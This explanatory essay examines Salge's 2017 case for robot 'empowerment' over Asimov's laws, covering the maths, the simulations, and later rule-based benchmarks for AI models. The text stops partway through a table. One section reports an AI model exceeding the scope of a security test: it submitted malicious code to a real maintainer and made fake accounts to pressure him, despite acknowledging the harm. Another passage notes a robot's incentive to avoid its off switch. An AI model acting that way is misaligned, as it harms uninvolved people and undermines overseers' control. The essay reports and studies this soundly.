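# Christoph Salge's 2017 essay on Asimov's laws and robot empowerment

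## What does the essay argue, and does its case against written rules still hold?

"Asimov's Laws won't stop robots harming humans so we've developed a better solution" is a short essay that the computer scientist Christoph Salge published in July 2017 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Salge worked at the University of Hertfordshire in England, was also affiliated with New York University, and held a Marie Curie fellowship from the European Union. He argues that rules written in words cannot reliably keep people safe around robots, and that robots should instead have a general drive to keep options open, both their own and those of the people near them. They should do this by maximising a quantity he calls empowerment.

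The essay popularises *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, a technical paper by Salge and his Hertfordshire colleague Daniel Polani that *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* had published on 29 June 2017.

The laws in both titles come from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two. Asimov held that the laws express what people want from any tool, and he did not think them especially novel. Salge and Polani sum up these wants as safety, compliance and robustness.

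### The argument in order

Salge begins with a safety measure from factories, where robots that assemble cars shut down when a person comes near. Stopping can be dangerous for a self-driving car, which may have to move to avoid a collision, or for a care robot, which may have to catch an old person who is falling. A robot that lives among people therefore needs guidance about how to act, as well as a switch that makes it stop.

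Salge rejects Asimov's Three Laws partly because they fail so often in the stories that he reads the stories as a deconstruction of them. He also objects to relying on any rule written in words. Someone has to translate the rule into a form that a robot can use, which requires understanding human language and the experience behind it, and a goal such as preventing harm means different things in different contexts. A robot that sticks to its rules may be unable to do what its makers hoped.

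The essay's central idea is empowerment, which Salge writes "stands for the opposite of helplessness". An agent has it when it can affect its situation and is aware that it can. The Hertfordshire group had worked since 2005 on turning this social notion into a number that a robot could compute by predicting the results of its actions. A robot that raised only its own empowerment would merely look after itself, so Salge adds that it must also maintain or improve human empowerment. Opening a locked door for someone raises that person's empowerment, restraining them lowers it, and a serious injury may end it altogether. Because the robot compares possible actions instead of looking up a rule, Salge expects it to cope with cases nobody foresaw, such as having to push a person out of the way of a falling object.

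The failure of written rules does not show that a numerical measure will work, and replacing the word "harm" with a measure does not remove the difficulty of defining it. Salge and Polani acknowledge that to compute human empowerment, a robot must pick out the human in its surroundings and have some model of what that person can do and perceive. They also point out that the choice of which human senses to model will affect which human capacities the robot protects. Choosing what to model therefore means deciding what counts as harm, just as writing a rule does. A designer who models only a person's position, for example, will get a robot that protects the person's freedom to move but takes no account of pain.

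The headline's "better solution" is also a much stronger claim than Salge makes in the essay. He writes that empowerment "could be an alternative", and closes by admitting that much work remains before it can run efficiently on any robot and produce good behaviour in all respects. The paper has "Replacement" in its title, but Salge and Polani say in it that they do not offer a complete account of ethical robot behaviour. They do not expect to reproduce what the Three Laws demand, only to capture the intuitions that make people agree with the laws. They also treat safety, compliance and robustness, for now, as secondary to the robot's main mission. Salge leaves that last qualification out of the essay. The omission matters because a reader of the headline would take empowerment for a full set of instructions, when the two researchers meant it to work alongside a task.

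### Can a robot understand a written rule?

Salge treats three objections to written rules as one: that robots cannot understand language, that language is ambiguous even among people, and that fixed rules fail in new situations. Some have held up much better than others since 2017.

Salge and Polani's paper is blunter about language than the essay. They wrote that robots of the day could not comply with a directive such as "do no harm", because a machine could not work out which facts were relevant to a rule or attach meaning to its words. Robots also sensed the world so differently from humans that Salge and Polani doubted the two could share a language at all. This was a common view among engineers. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall roboticists saying in 2009 that Asimov's laws are in English, and "how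 the heck do you program that?"

Nobody has to turn written rules into code any more. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind write a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English, and paste it in front of the request they send to an AI model. The model receives a description of a situation, often with a picture, and an instruction, such as to leave a kitchen with the stove on. It outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution.

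To measure how well this works, the team built a benchmark called ASIMOV. One part consists of images. The researchers started with ordinary scenes filmed by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. One model proposed a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it to the image. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene. Another part consists of text scenarios that a model wrote from 338,265 injury cases in American hospital records for 2023. A third part poses dilemmas, some from science fiction. The collection holds about 2.9 million instructions, but the scores come from a far smaller validation set of 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. The score is the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches the human one.

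The researchers also ran the test in an "adversary" mode. There the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still adhering strictly to its constitution, so that whatever good judgment remains has to come from the written rules. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024:

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
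| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best machine-written constitution (128 rules, amended) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The small gain from the Three Laws in normal mode deserves little weight. Without a constitution, the model answers the vaguer question of whether the instruction is undesirable, so the two rows are not quite comparable. On the injury scenarios alone, the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%, differences of a handful of questions. The overall level of the scores does count against Salge, because a model that is now two years old could read Asimov's laws in English, apply them to a kitchen or a workshop, and agree with people about six times in seven.

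Part of the objection still holds, but it concerns robots' bodies more than language. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the successor benchmark, *ASIMOV-2.0*, which includes rules that depend on a particular robot's build, such as limits on its force or reach. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every major model in that test had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the visual scene together. Those models dated from 2025 and included GPT-5. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a toolkit for testing AI models that control robots, tested six newer models on four unsafe instructions. Four of the six refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. People expect far greater reliability from a machine with a gripper. But the models were refusing instructions in ordinary language,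 which no robot in 2017 could have understood well enough to refuse.

### Ambiguity, and cases nobody foresaw

Better comprehension does not remove ambiguity. Salge and Polani point to the courts, where people argue over what constitutes harm, and to the amendments to the US Constitution, short sentences that people have spent decades interpreting. Sermanet and colleagues at DeepMind encountered the same problem in a live demonstration. Their rule-checking model flagged cutting a banana because it misclassified the banana as fragile, and flagged cutting an egg under a rule against harming living things. They treat the banana as a lapse of common sense but the egg as a moral question on which people themselves disagree, so better comprehension will not settle the egg case.

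The comparison with law also works against Salge, though, because societies govern people with ambiguous sentences and interpret them rather than give them up. AI developers have done the same, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* illustrates. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave, and the revision of 29 October 2026 arranges it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the document discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and advises seeking clarification where needed. He still classes it as a set of principles and rules of action, and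 contrasts it with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Both documents are written in prose, but one of OpenAI's values, human agency, comes close to what Salge wanted to compute. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

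Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), the story that first states the Three Laws, clearly illustrates the objection that fixed rules fail in new situations, because the failure in it doesn't come from misunderstanding the words. Two engineers on Mercury need selenium for their life support, and one of them casually orders a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some. Speedy was expensive, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law, which requires self-protection, and the selenium pool holds a danger that the engineers don't know about. Near the pool, self-protection drives the robot back; further away, the order draws it in again. It ends up running in a circle at the distance where the two balance. One engineer breaks the loop by walking into danger himself, which triggers the First Law.

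Each of Speedy's settings had a sensible reason, but the combination was useless. Yet the story supports Salge less than it first appears to. If the laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would have followed the order despite the danger. It circles because its laws act as forces of varying strength, which is a problem for any scheme that adds several drives together. Salge and Polani discuss one such scheme, a weighted sum of different kinds of empowerment. A robot that tries to increase this sum can also get stuck where two drives cancel out. They offer only a conjecture about how to set the weights without being arbitrary.

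The objection still holds as a general point, and the people who write rules for AI accept it. Sermanet and colleagues say that a perfect constitution does not exist, since nobody can fully predict the future, and that rules need common sense to go with them. They did try to automate the search for exceptions by having one model repeatedly generate a case that breaks a rule and then amend the rule to cover it. For example, the First Law, read literally, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient whose life depends on the surgery, so an amendment changes the law to focus on minimising harm.

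Amendment had uneven results. Five rounds raised the average score of one machine-written set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds made the Three Laws worse, as the table shows, with most of the loss in adversary mode. This is probably because amendments tend to make rules more general, and general rules leave more for the reader to interpret. A two-line constitution titled "Theory of Mind: Good Person" scored 88.8% in normal mode and 61.3% with the adversary. The best constitution, about 300,000 characters long, held up much better under attack. Someone who writes rules for a robot can try to foresee the cases, which takes roughly that much text, or can write briefly and rely on the model's judgment.

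### A model that knew better and attacked anyway

Salge does not ask whether a robot that understands a rule will follow it, and in 2017 there was little reason to. The question came up in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these runs, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports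 that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute then looked into why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised the run up to just before the malicious submission, and added statements to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In separate tests, they let the model continue the task from the edited summary, with a simulator standing in for the internet, and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people.

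The size of that gap depends on the wording. It showed clearly in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5, the one model that did not attack, may have held back partly because it suspected it was being evaluated. One result favours written rules. Mythos 5 attacked in every run despite knowing the harm, but in only 3 of 25 after the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary. Three attacks are still alarming after so plain a prohibition.

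OpenAI's revised Spec contains a rule aimed at this kind of failure. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. But OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document, according to a Reuters story that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

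This suggests a better argument for empowerment than the one Salge gave. In his and Polani's design, the robot computes a value for each state it could reach and moves to the state with the highest value, so there is no separate step at which it could understand the value and disregard it. This advantage exists only if the robot really does maximise that value, and it covers only people whom the robot recognises as people. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding, on bad evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was a file in his project that any programmer who uses an AI assistant might keep. A robot that made the same mistake about a person in front of it would not see that person as a human whose empowerment it should protect.

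## What is empowerment, and how would a robot compute it?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's possible actions can change what it will later perceive. The idea began more with animals than with robots. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv at Hertfordshire were looking for one quantity that could guide any creature, whatever its body. In *Empowerment*, they noted that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person for much the same reason: each brings more options.

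Counting the available actions would be the simplest measure, but several actions can lead to the same result, and one action can lead to different results on different occasions. So Klyubin and colleagues turned to information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel, with actions going in at one end and perceptions coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that can pass through it:

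E = max over p(a) of I(S; A)

Here A is the action, or sequence of actions, that the agent might carry out, and S is what its senses register afterwards. The distribution p(a) assigns a probability to each possible action. The mutual information I(S; A) is the average number of bits that someone who saw only S would learn about A. It equals H(S) − H(S|A), the uncertainty about what the agent will perceive minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is the highest value of I(S; A) across all possible choices of p(a).

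An example with three buttons shows why the formula needs the maximum. The first button always turns a lamp on, the second always turns it off, and the third does one or the other at random. Pressing all three equally often would transmit about 0.67 bits to the lamp, while pressing only the first two equally often would transmit 1 bit. Empowerment is the maximum, so it is 1 bit, and the random button does not lower it.

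An agent's empowerment includes only the influence that the agent can perceive. *Empowerment*, a 2013 introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, describes a simulated agent that can push a box around a grid. The agent's empowerment is higher near the box if it can sense the box, but the same on every square if it can't.

### Having an option without using it

The formula concerns what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent without its controller, leaving only the "empty shell" of its body. The probabilities that produce the maximum therefore don't predict the agent's behaviour. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe them as a tool for scoring a situation.

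*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, the paper behind the essay, gives the example of a robot near a cliff. The robot might prefer to stand where it has the option of jumping off, because jumping leads somewhere that no other action does. It would not jump, since at the bottom it would be broken or face a long climb. If its footing is unreliable, it will stay a little further back, because it can no longer be sure of staying on top.

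Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this potential empowerment, and contrast it with effective empowerment, the influence that an agent's behaviour actually has. A hiker who stays on a summit with every trail open is in control, but doesn't exert control until setting off down one. Salge blurs the difference when he writes of robots acting to increase "their influence on the world", which sounds like a drive to interfere. He means potential empowerment, which would often lead a robot to stay where it has many options, like the hiker on the summit.

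### The locked door in numbers

Salge gives no figures for his examples of the locked door and the restrained person in The Conversation, so the numbers here are illustrative. When the outcome of every action is certain, the formula reduces to log2 of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose a person in a locked room can reach four places within the robot's time horizon, which is the number of steps it looks ahead. Their empowerment is log2 4, or 2 bits. If opening the door lets them reach four more places, it rises to log2 8, or 3 bits. If someone holds the person completely still, only one outcome is possible, and their empowerment is log2 1, or 0 bits.

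Because empowerment is measured on a logarithmic scale, the same door adds less empowerment for a person who can already reach many places. A door to four more places adds one bit for someone who can already reach four, but only about 0.06 bits for someone who can already reach a hundred.

Empowerment falls quickly when actions are unreliable. Two actions, such as stepping left and stepping right, give 1 bit if they always work. If each misfires one time in ten and sends the person the other way, empowerment is 1 − H(0.1), where H(0.1) is the uncertainty of a one-in-ten event, about 0.47 bits. A 10% fault therefore removes nearly half the empowerment, leaving about 0.53 bits. If the actions misfire half the time, empowerment is zero, although the person can still move. If they misfire every time, it is 1 bit again, because an action that always does the opposite is perfectly predictable.

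### From a score to an action

A robot usually uses empowerment to choose its actions greedily, meaning that it looks for the best next state and plans no further. For each available action, it uses its forward model to predict the resulting situation and computes the empowerment there. It then picks the action with the highest score. If opening the door led to 3 bits of empowerment, waiting to 2, and holding the person still to 0, the robot would open the door. When an action has several possible outcomes, the robot averages the empowerment over them.

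The robot could instead score every situation in advance and plan a route to the best one, but most realistic settings have far too many situations for that. In systems that move smoothly, the procedure becomes hill-climbing. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes the classical version as a loop of estimating the capacity, finding the direction in which it rises fastest, acting in that direction, and repeating.

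Nobody has to specify a goal. A simulated pendulum under this kind of control swings up and balances, because small pushes make the most difference when it is upright. Nobody has to add a penalty for destruction either, since a broken robot can't affect anything and so has zero empowerment.

### Three quantities, two of them in the essay

The actions and perceptions in the formula can belong to different agents. Salge and Polani use this to define three quantities and loosely match each to one of Asimov's laws. In every case the robot chooses only its own actions.

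| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose perceptions | Closest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First (do no harm) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second (obey) |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third (protect yourself) |

Salge's essay in The Conversation covers only human and robot empowerment. He quotes all three of Asimov's laws but does not mention transfer empowerment, so the essay has no counterpart to the law on obedience.

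The paper's counterpart is weak. A robot that maximises transfer empowerment will stay where the person can affect it, which Salge and Polani call "operational proximity". In one of their simulations, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring at that distance, where a person can stop the robot by stepping towards it. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, and transfer empowerment is high wherever there is a line of sight. Salge and Polani built in the copying, so this simulation shows that a responsive robot would score well, but not that a robot would become responsive to raise its score.

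They hope that people would learn which gestures produce which reactions, and so acquire a simple command language. But they also point out that the calculation depends only on how consistent the reactions are. A robot that always did the reverse of what a person wanted would therefore score as well as an obedient one, just as two perfectly inverted actions still give 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove something similar about a related measure, how much the course of events reveals about a person's goal. It stays the same if someone rewires the person's controls so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome, even though a user would notice the difference at once.

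### What the researchers had simulated

The essay gives its experimental evidence in one sentence. Salge writes that when he and his colleagues "tried simulating" robots in various scenarios, the robots often acted in surprisingly natural ways. He does not name the scenarios, but the paper describes them.

One example is a flat space with a person, a robot and a laser beam. The beam stops the person from passing but does not harm the robot, whose body can block it. Salge and Polani computed the person's empowerment for each position the robot might take. It was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let the person through, and low when the robot stood right beside the person and got in the way. The advantage of blocking the beam was pronounced only when the person was close enough to walk past the beam.

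This simulation produces a map of scores, from which the researchers infer how a robot would move. Far from the person, the robot's position makes no difference to the score, so a greedy robot that started there would have no reason to come and help.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton ran a richer test in a dungeon game, described in their 2016 paper *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. They used empowerment to choose the actions of a companion, a computer-controlled character that accompanies the player. The player, companion and enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait in rooms joined by corridors. For each possible action, the companion calculates a weighted sum of three expected values: 0.5 times the player's empowerment, 0.3 times transfer empowerment and 0.2 times its own empowerment. It looks two steps ahead and takes the action with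 the highest sum.

Some of the companion's resulting behaviour does look natural. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy. It also avoided squares where it would block the player's path. When it maximised only its own empowerment, it stayed out of narrow corridors because it had few moves there, and so would have lost the player. Adding transfer empowerment made it follow the player.

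In the most complicated scenario, enemies threatened both characters at once. The companion escaped its own attacker and let the player take a hit, then killed the player's enemy, and finally its own. This order violates Asimov's ranking, but it arguably served the player, who lost a little health and kept an ally. When the researchers reduced the player's health so that the same hit would be fatal, the companion sacrificed itself.

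These results are encouraging, but the evaluation was qualitative. The researchers designed scenarios and described what the companion did, leaving the question of how people would experience it to later work. They experimented to find weights that worked in all their scenarios, so the scenarios are not an independent test of those weights. The companion followed the player through the corridor when the transfer weight was at least 0.3, which is the value they used. They also had to add two corrections to the formula to remove unwanted behaviour. The essay's statement that the robots need no scenario-specific programming is true of the formula, which stayed the same from room to room, but tuning it took human judgment.

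Transfer empowerment in the game was also measured from the companion's actions to the player's perceptions, the reverse of the direction in the 2017 paper. The game therefore rewarded the companion for being able to influence the player. Salge and Polani later preferred the other direction, partly because a robot that seeks influence over a person has an incentive to take control away from them. The companion's behaviour is therefore not evidence for the proposed counterpart to the Second Law.

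### The robot that followed people

The paper also describes a physical robot, which Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) built to follow a human co-worker around a room with obstacles. It learned from 950 recorded data points how its wheel speeds changed its position. The researchers then calculated its empowerment across the room in advance. Empowerment was high on open floor and low in corners and near obstacles.

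This was only the robot's own empowerment. The robot followed the person because of a separate step that the researchers programmed by hand. While the robot was running, the software scaled the map to give higher scores to positions nearer the person, and set every position within one metre of the person to zero. The robot then took a path around the obstacles to a spot that was as close to the person as the one straight behind them but gave the robot more room to move.

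The physical test supports the claim that empowerment can keep a robot from getting stuck, but not the claim that a robot can protect people by computing their empowerment, because the calculation did not include the person's options. People were protected by a fixed distance and by a circuit that cut power to the wheels if anything came too close. These measures closely resemble the factory precaution that Salge dismisses as a "quick fix".

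### Why the weights and the horizon are hard to set

Salge and Polani reject combining the three quantities by Asimov's ranking, which would mean maximising human empowerment first and considering the others only to break ties. Exact ties would almost never occur. Some action will always raise human empowerment by a tiny amount, and the robot would take it no matter how much harm it suffered. They imagine a choice between giving one person a scratch and letting every robot on Earth be destroyed. Following a strict ranking would mean letting the robots be destroyed.

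A weighted sum avoids that result but leaves the weights arbitrary. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot which looked far enough ahead would need only human empowerment. It would keep itself in working order and respond to people because both would give people more options later. In the scratch example, it would foresee all the injuries that the lost robots could have prevented.

A robot cannot look far ahead because the number of possible action sequences grows too quickly. With five possible actions at each step, there are 5 sequences of one step, 25 of two, 3,125 of five and nearly 9.8 million of ten. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions.

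If outcomes are certain, the robot can ignore duplicate sequences that end in the same place. In an early test in a ten-by-ten maze, which Salge and colleagues reproduce, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. That means the 3,125 sequences led to only 11 squares from the worst position and 46 from the best. This shortcut doesn't work when outcomes are noisy. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts by giving all sequences equal probability. It then repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results stand out from the average, until the score settles. A greedy robot has to do this for every next situation it considers.

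Two years before the essay, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) wrote in *Efficient Empowerment* that the amount of computation required had been the factor limiting the method, and they judged the standard algorithm unsuitable for a robot in operation. One of the faster approximations, used in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), treats actions as small nudges to a system, assumes that the response is proportional to the nudge, and adds noise that follows a bell curve. This makes the capacity much easier to calculate, though it suits a swinging pendulum better than a door that is either locked or open. Ji and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that nobody had yet found a scalable way to maximise potential empowerment in continuous settings with many dimensions, which is where most useful robots work.

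A horizon can also be too long. Salge and colleagues point out that with a long enough horizon, an agent that can reach every square from every other square gets the same score everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". The horizon has to be long enough to include the door, but short enough that the agent's distance from the door still affects its score.

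### What the robot has to know about a person

To compute its own empowerment, a robot needs a model of its motors and sensors, which it can learn by moving around. To compute a person's empowerment, it needs a model of what that person can do and perceive. The locked-door example shows how much the score depends on this model. If the model registers only which room the person is in, the four places in the locked room count as one, so the person has 0 bits before the door opens and 1 bit after, instead of 2 and 3. If the model omits that the person uses a wheelchair and that the doorway has a step, the robot will overestimate the person's empowerment by one bit once the door is open.

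Uncertainty from a robot's poor model has the same effect on the calculation as real noise in the world, so a robot that predicts someone's movements badly will underestimate how much control that person has.

The robot must also predict its own actions. In the model Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, a person's empowerment depends on the policy the robot will follow while the person acts. Four extra places beyond a door add one bit to the person's empowerment only if the robot will not stand in the doorway.

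## Do the essay's examples follow from the principle?

Salge's essay in The Conversation relies on short examples: a falling object, a film about robots that lock people up, a locked door, and an injury. He states what a robot driven by empowerment would do in each, but doesn't show the calculation. The greedy rule, under which the robot takes the action with the highest expected human empowerment, is simple enough to apply by hand with illustrative numbers.

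### The falling object

Suppose a person standing under a falling object has 4 bits of empowerment, and the robot predicts a 10% chance that the object will miss. If the robot does nothing, expected human empowerment is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 bits, because a dead person has none. If the robot pushes the person out of the way, the person is bruised but keeps 3 bits. The robot therefore pushes, as Salge expects, without needing a rule that makes an exception for falling objects. With these numbers, it would push whenever it put the chance of a miss below 75%.

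The result depends on that prediction. A robot that mistakes a balloon for a brick will make the same calculation and knock someone over, even though leaving them alone would have preserved all 4 bits of empowerment. The object also has to land within the robot's time horizon, or the robot will judge standing still to be perfectly safe.

Salge also writes that the robot would "generally avoid" pushing people, which doesn't follow so easily. The greedy rule scores the situation after the push, so a push lowers the score only if it leaves the person hurt or worse placed. Empowerment varies from place to place, as it did in the early maze test, so a robot that could harmlessly shove someone towards a better spot would score higher for doing so, even if the person wanted to stay put. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* does include an argument that a robot that gets in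 the way adds noise to a person's control over events, which lowers the score. That discourages continual meddling, but not a single well-aimed shove, because the noise doesn't persist afterwards.

### Locking people up for their own good

In the film *I, Robot*, robots confine people to minimise the overall harm to them. Salge writes that his principle would avoid this, because confinement reduces human empowerment. For ordinary risks he is right. If confinement leaves a person 1 bit of empowerment for certain, while freedom leaves 4 bits with a 1% chance of death, then freedom scores an expected 3.96 bits and the robot leaves the person free. A robot that only minimised harm would lock them up to remove the 1% risk.

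However, under this principle the robot only weighs the loss of freedom against other losses, so enough danger will outweigh it. If the robot predicts an 80% chance of death outside, freedom is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 bits and confinement is worth 1 bit, so the robot will confine the person. Many people would choose a shelter at those odds, but the robot decides from its own prediction and doesn't take a person's refusal into account.

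The less confinement restricts people, the lower the risk of death at which the robot imposes it. If confinement reduces a person from 4 bits (16 outcomes) to 3 bits (8 outcomes), the robot confines them once the predicted risk of death passes 25%. The logarithm makes this worse for people who have many options, because halving someone's options always removes exactly 1 bit. For a person with 20 bits, or about a million distinguishable outcomes, 1 bit is a twentieth of the total, so the robot would take away half a million outcomes if the risk of death were above 5%.

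Salge and Polani call the time horizon a critical limitation, because a robot that looks only a short way ahead can't allow for things that are unwelcome now but beneficial later. They compare this trade-off to lawmaking, where governments curtail freedom in the short term to limit long-term damage, as in environmental policy. For now they consider human empowerment best suited to preventing immediate obstruction, and they would like to extend the horizon.

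But a longer horizon also includes more danger. At a risk of 1% a day, a person's chance of survival is 99% over one day and falls below 25% after 138 days. A robot that looked that far ahead would choose the 1-bit cell over 4 bits of freedom. This calculation holds the bits fixed. In reality, a free person could reach more outcomes as the horizon grew, which would favor freedom. Still, the short horizon is part of what stops the robot from locking people up, even though it also makes the robot overlook long-term benefits.

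In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a press release from the paper's publisher, Frontiers, Salge said that people do not want to be "oppressively protected" to minimise any chance of harm. The formula avoids such protection only while the predicted dangers are small. To rule out confinement altogether, a designer would have to add a constraint, such as a requirement of consent, which is the kind of rule Salge hoped to do without.

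### Injuries that cost nothing

The essay says that "significantly hurting" people could remove their empowerment altogether. In the press release, Salge goes further and says that a robot would try to keep a person "alive and free from injury". The dungeon game in which he and his colleagues tested their companion suggests that keeping a person alive follows from the principle much more readily than keeping them free from injury.

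Characters in the game lose health points when an arrow hits them, but a character with one point left can move and shoot as well as a character with ten. Guckelsberger and colleagues found that the companion protected the player only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points. If the player had ten points and the companion looked two steps ahead, a hit made no difference to the player's score.

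It also made no difference who fired. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, an interview about his work, Salge recalled that the companion ignored the loss of the first eight or nine points out of ten, and would occasionally shoot the player "just for laughs". It actually did this because shooting and not shooting had the same score, and nothing in the formula broke the tie in the player's favour.

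The researchers fixed this by making a character's ability to act depend on its health. An action now works with probability γ, the character's current health divided by its maximum health. If it fails, the result is the same as if the character had stood idle. If a character has four actions that lead to four different places, and a failed action counts as a fifth outcome, its empowerment over one step is γ × log2 4. That is 2 bits at full health, 1.8 bits after losing one of ten health points, and 1 bit at half health. Every hit now lowers the player's empowerment, so the companion protects the player from wounds as well as from death.

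Guckelsberger and colleagues regard this correction as a shortcut. They argue that injured animals do lose abilities, so games are the exception, and that a companion that looked far enough ahead would not need the correction. This is fair for a broken leg. But a person who breathes in asbestos may lose no ability for decades, much further ahead than any robot could compute, and a person who is slapped in the face may not lose any ability at all.

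The correction also relies on the game's health score. The designer of a real robot would have to decide what counts as health and how quickly ability declines as health worsens, and so would again have to define harm.

### A companion that fled from the player

The companion also tried to stay out of the player's line of fire, because its forward model assumed that the player chose at random among all the available actions, including shooting the companion. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion was acting as if the player were "kind of a psychopath". The player can move in four directions, wait or shoot. If the companion has 3 bits of empowerment and one hit would kill it, its expected empowerment in the line of fire is therefore 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 bits, which is lower than it would be almost anywhere else.

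The researchers addressed this with a trust assumption. Before averaging, the software deletes any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. In the example, this removes shooting, so the expected value returns to 3 bits and the companion can stay where it is. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider the health correction dispensable, but they call this kind of coordination strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

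Salge writes that the method typically requires only a model of how the real world works. One can defend this claim in the companion example. The companion fled because it had a bad model of the player, and it would have had little reason to flee if it had learned how players really behave. But the trust assumption is the programmers' decision that the companion should treat the player as harmless to it, not a better estimate of what players do.

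The trust assumption would have awkward effects on a real robot. Salge and Polani favour it because the robot could then concentrate on actual threats instead of guarding against every malicious or careless person. But someone who presses the off switch also reduces the robot's empowerment to zero. A robot that gives enough weight to its own empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid anyone who can reach the switch, unless it makes the trust assumption, in which case it fails to foresee that anyone will press the switch.

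The researchers also set the weight on the player's empowerment by hand, and reversing its sign turned the character into an adversary. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) kept the framework and the type of game but changed this weight from 0.5 to −0.5. The character then acted to raise its own empowerment and lower the player's. Different weights produced characters ranging from opportunists to "super-villains". When the researchers added features such as lava and turrets to the levels and gave the characters new abilities, the adversary adapted without any change to its policy.

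Almost any objective becomes harmful if someone reverses its sign, so this flaw is not specific to empowerment. But it does weaken Salge's argument that the ability to cope with unforeseen situations is a reason to expect safe behaviour, because the adversary had that ability too.

### Whose door is it?

Salge writes that opening a locked door for someone would increase their empowerment. But there is often somebody on the other side. When a robot opens a front door for a burglar, the burglar gains options and the resident who locked it loses some. The essay discusses human empowerment as if only one human were present, and each of the paper's simulations contains just one.

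Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how an assistant that helps one person affects another person's empowerment. They simulated 5×5 grids with walls and boxes, where a user and a bystander each walk to a target square and receive a new target when they arrive. The researchers trained the assistant by trial and error to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead, ignoring the bystander's. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

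They did this for four kinds of assistant, with 100 random layouts for each. For comparison, they trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
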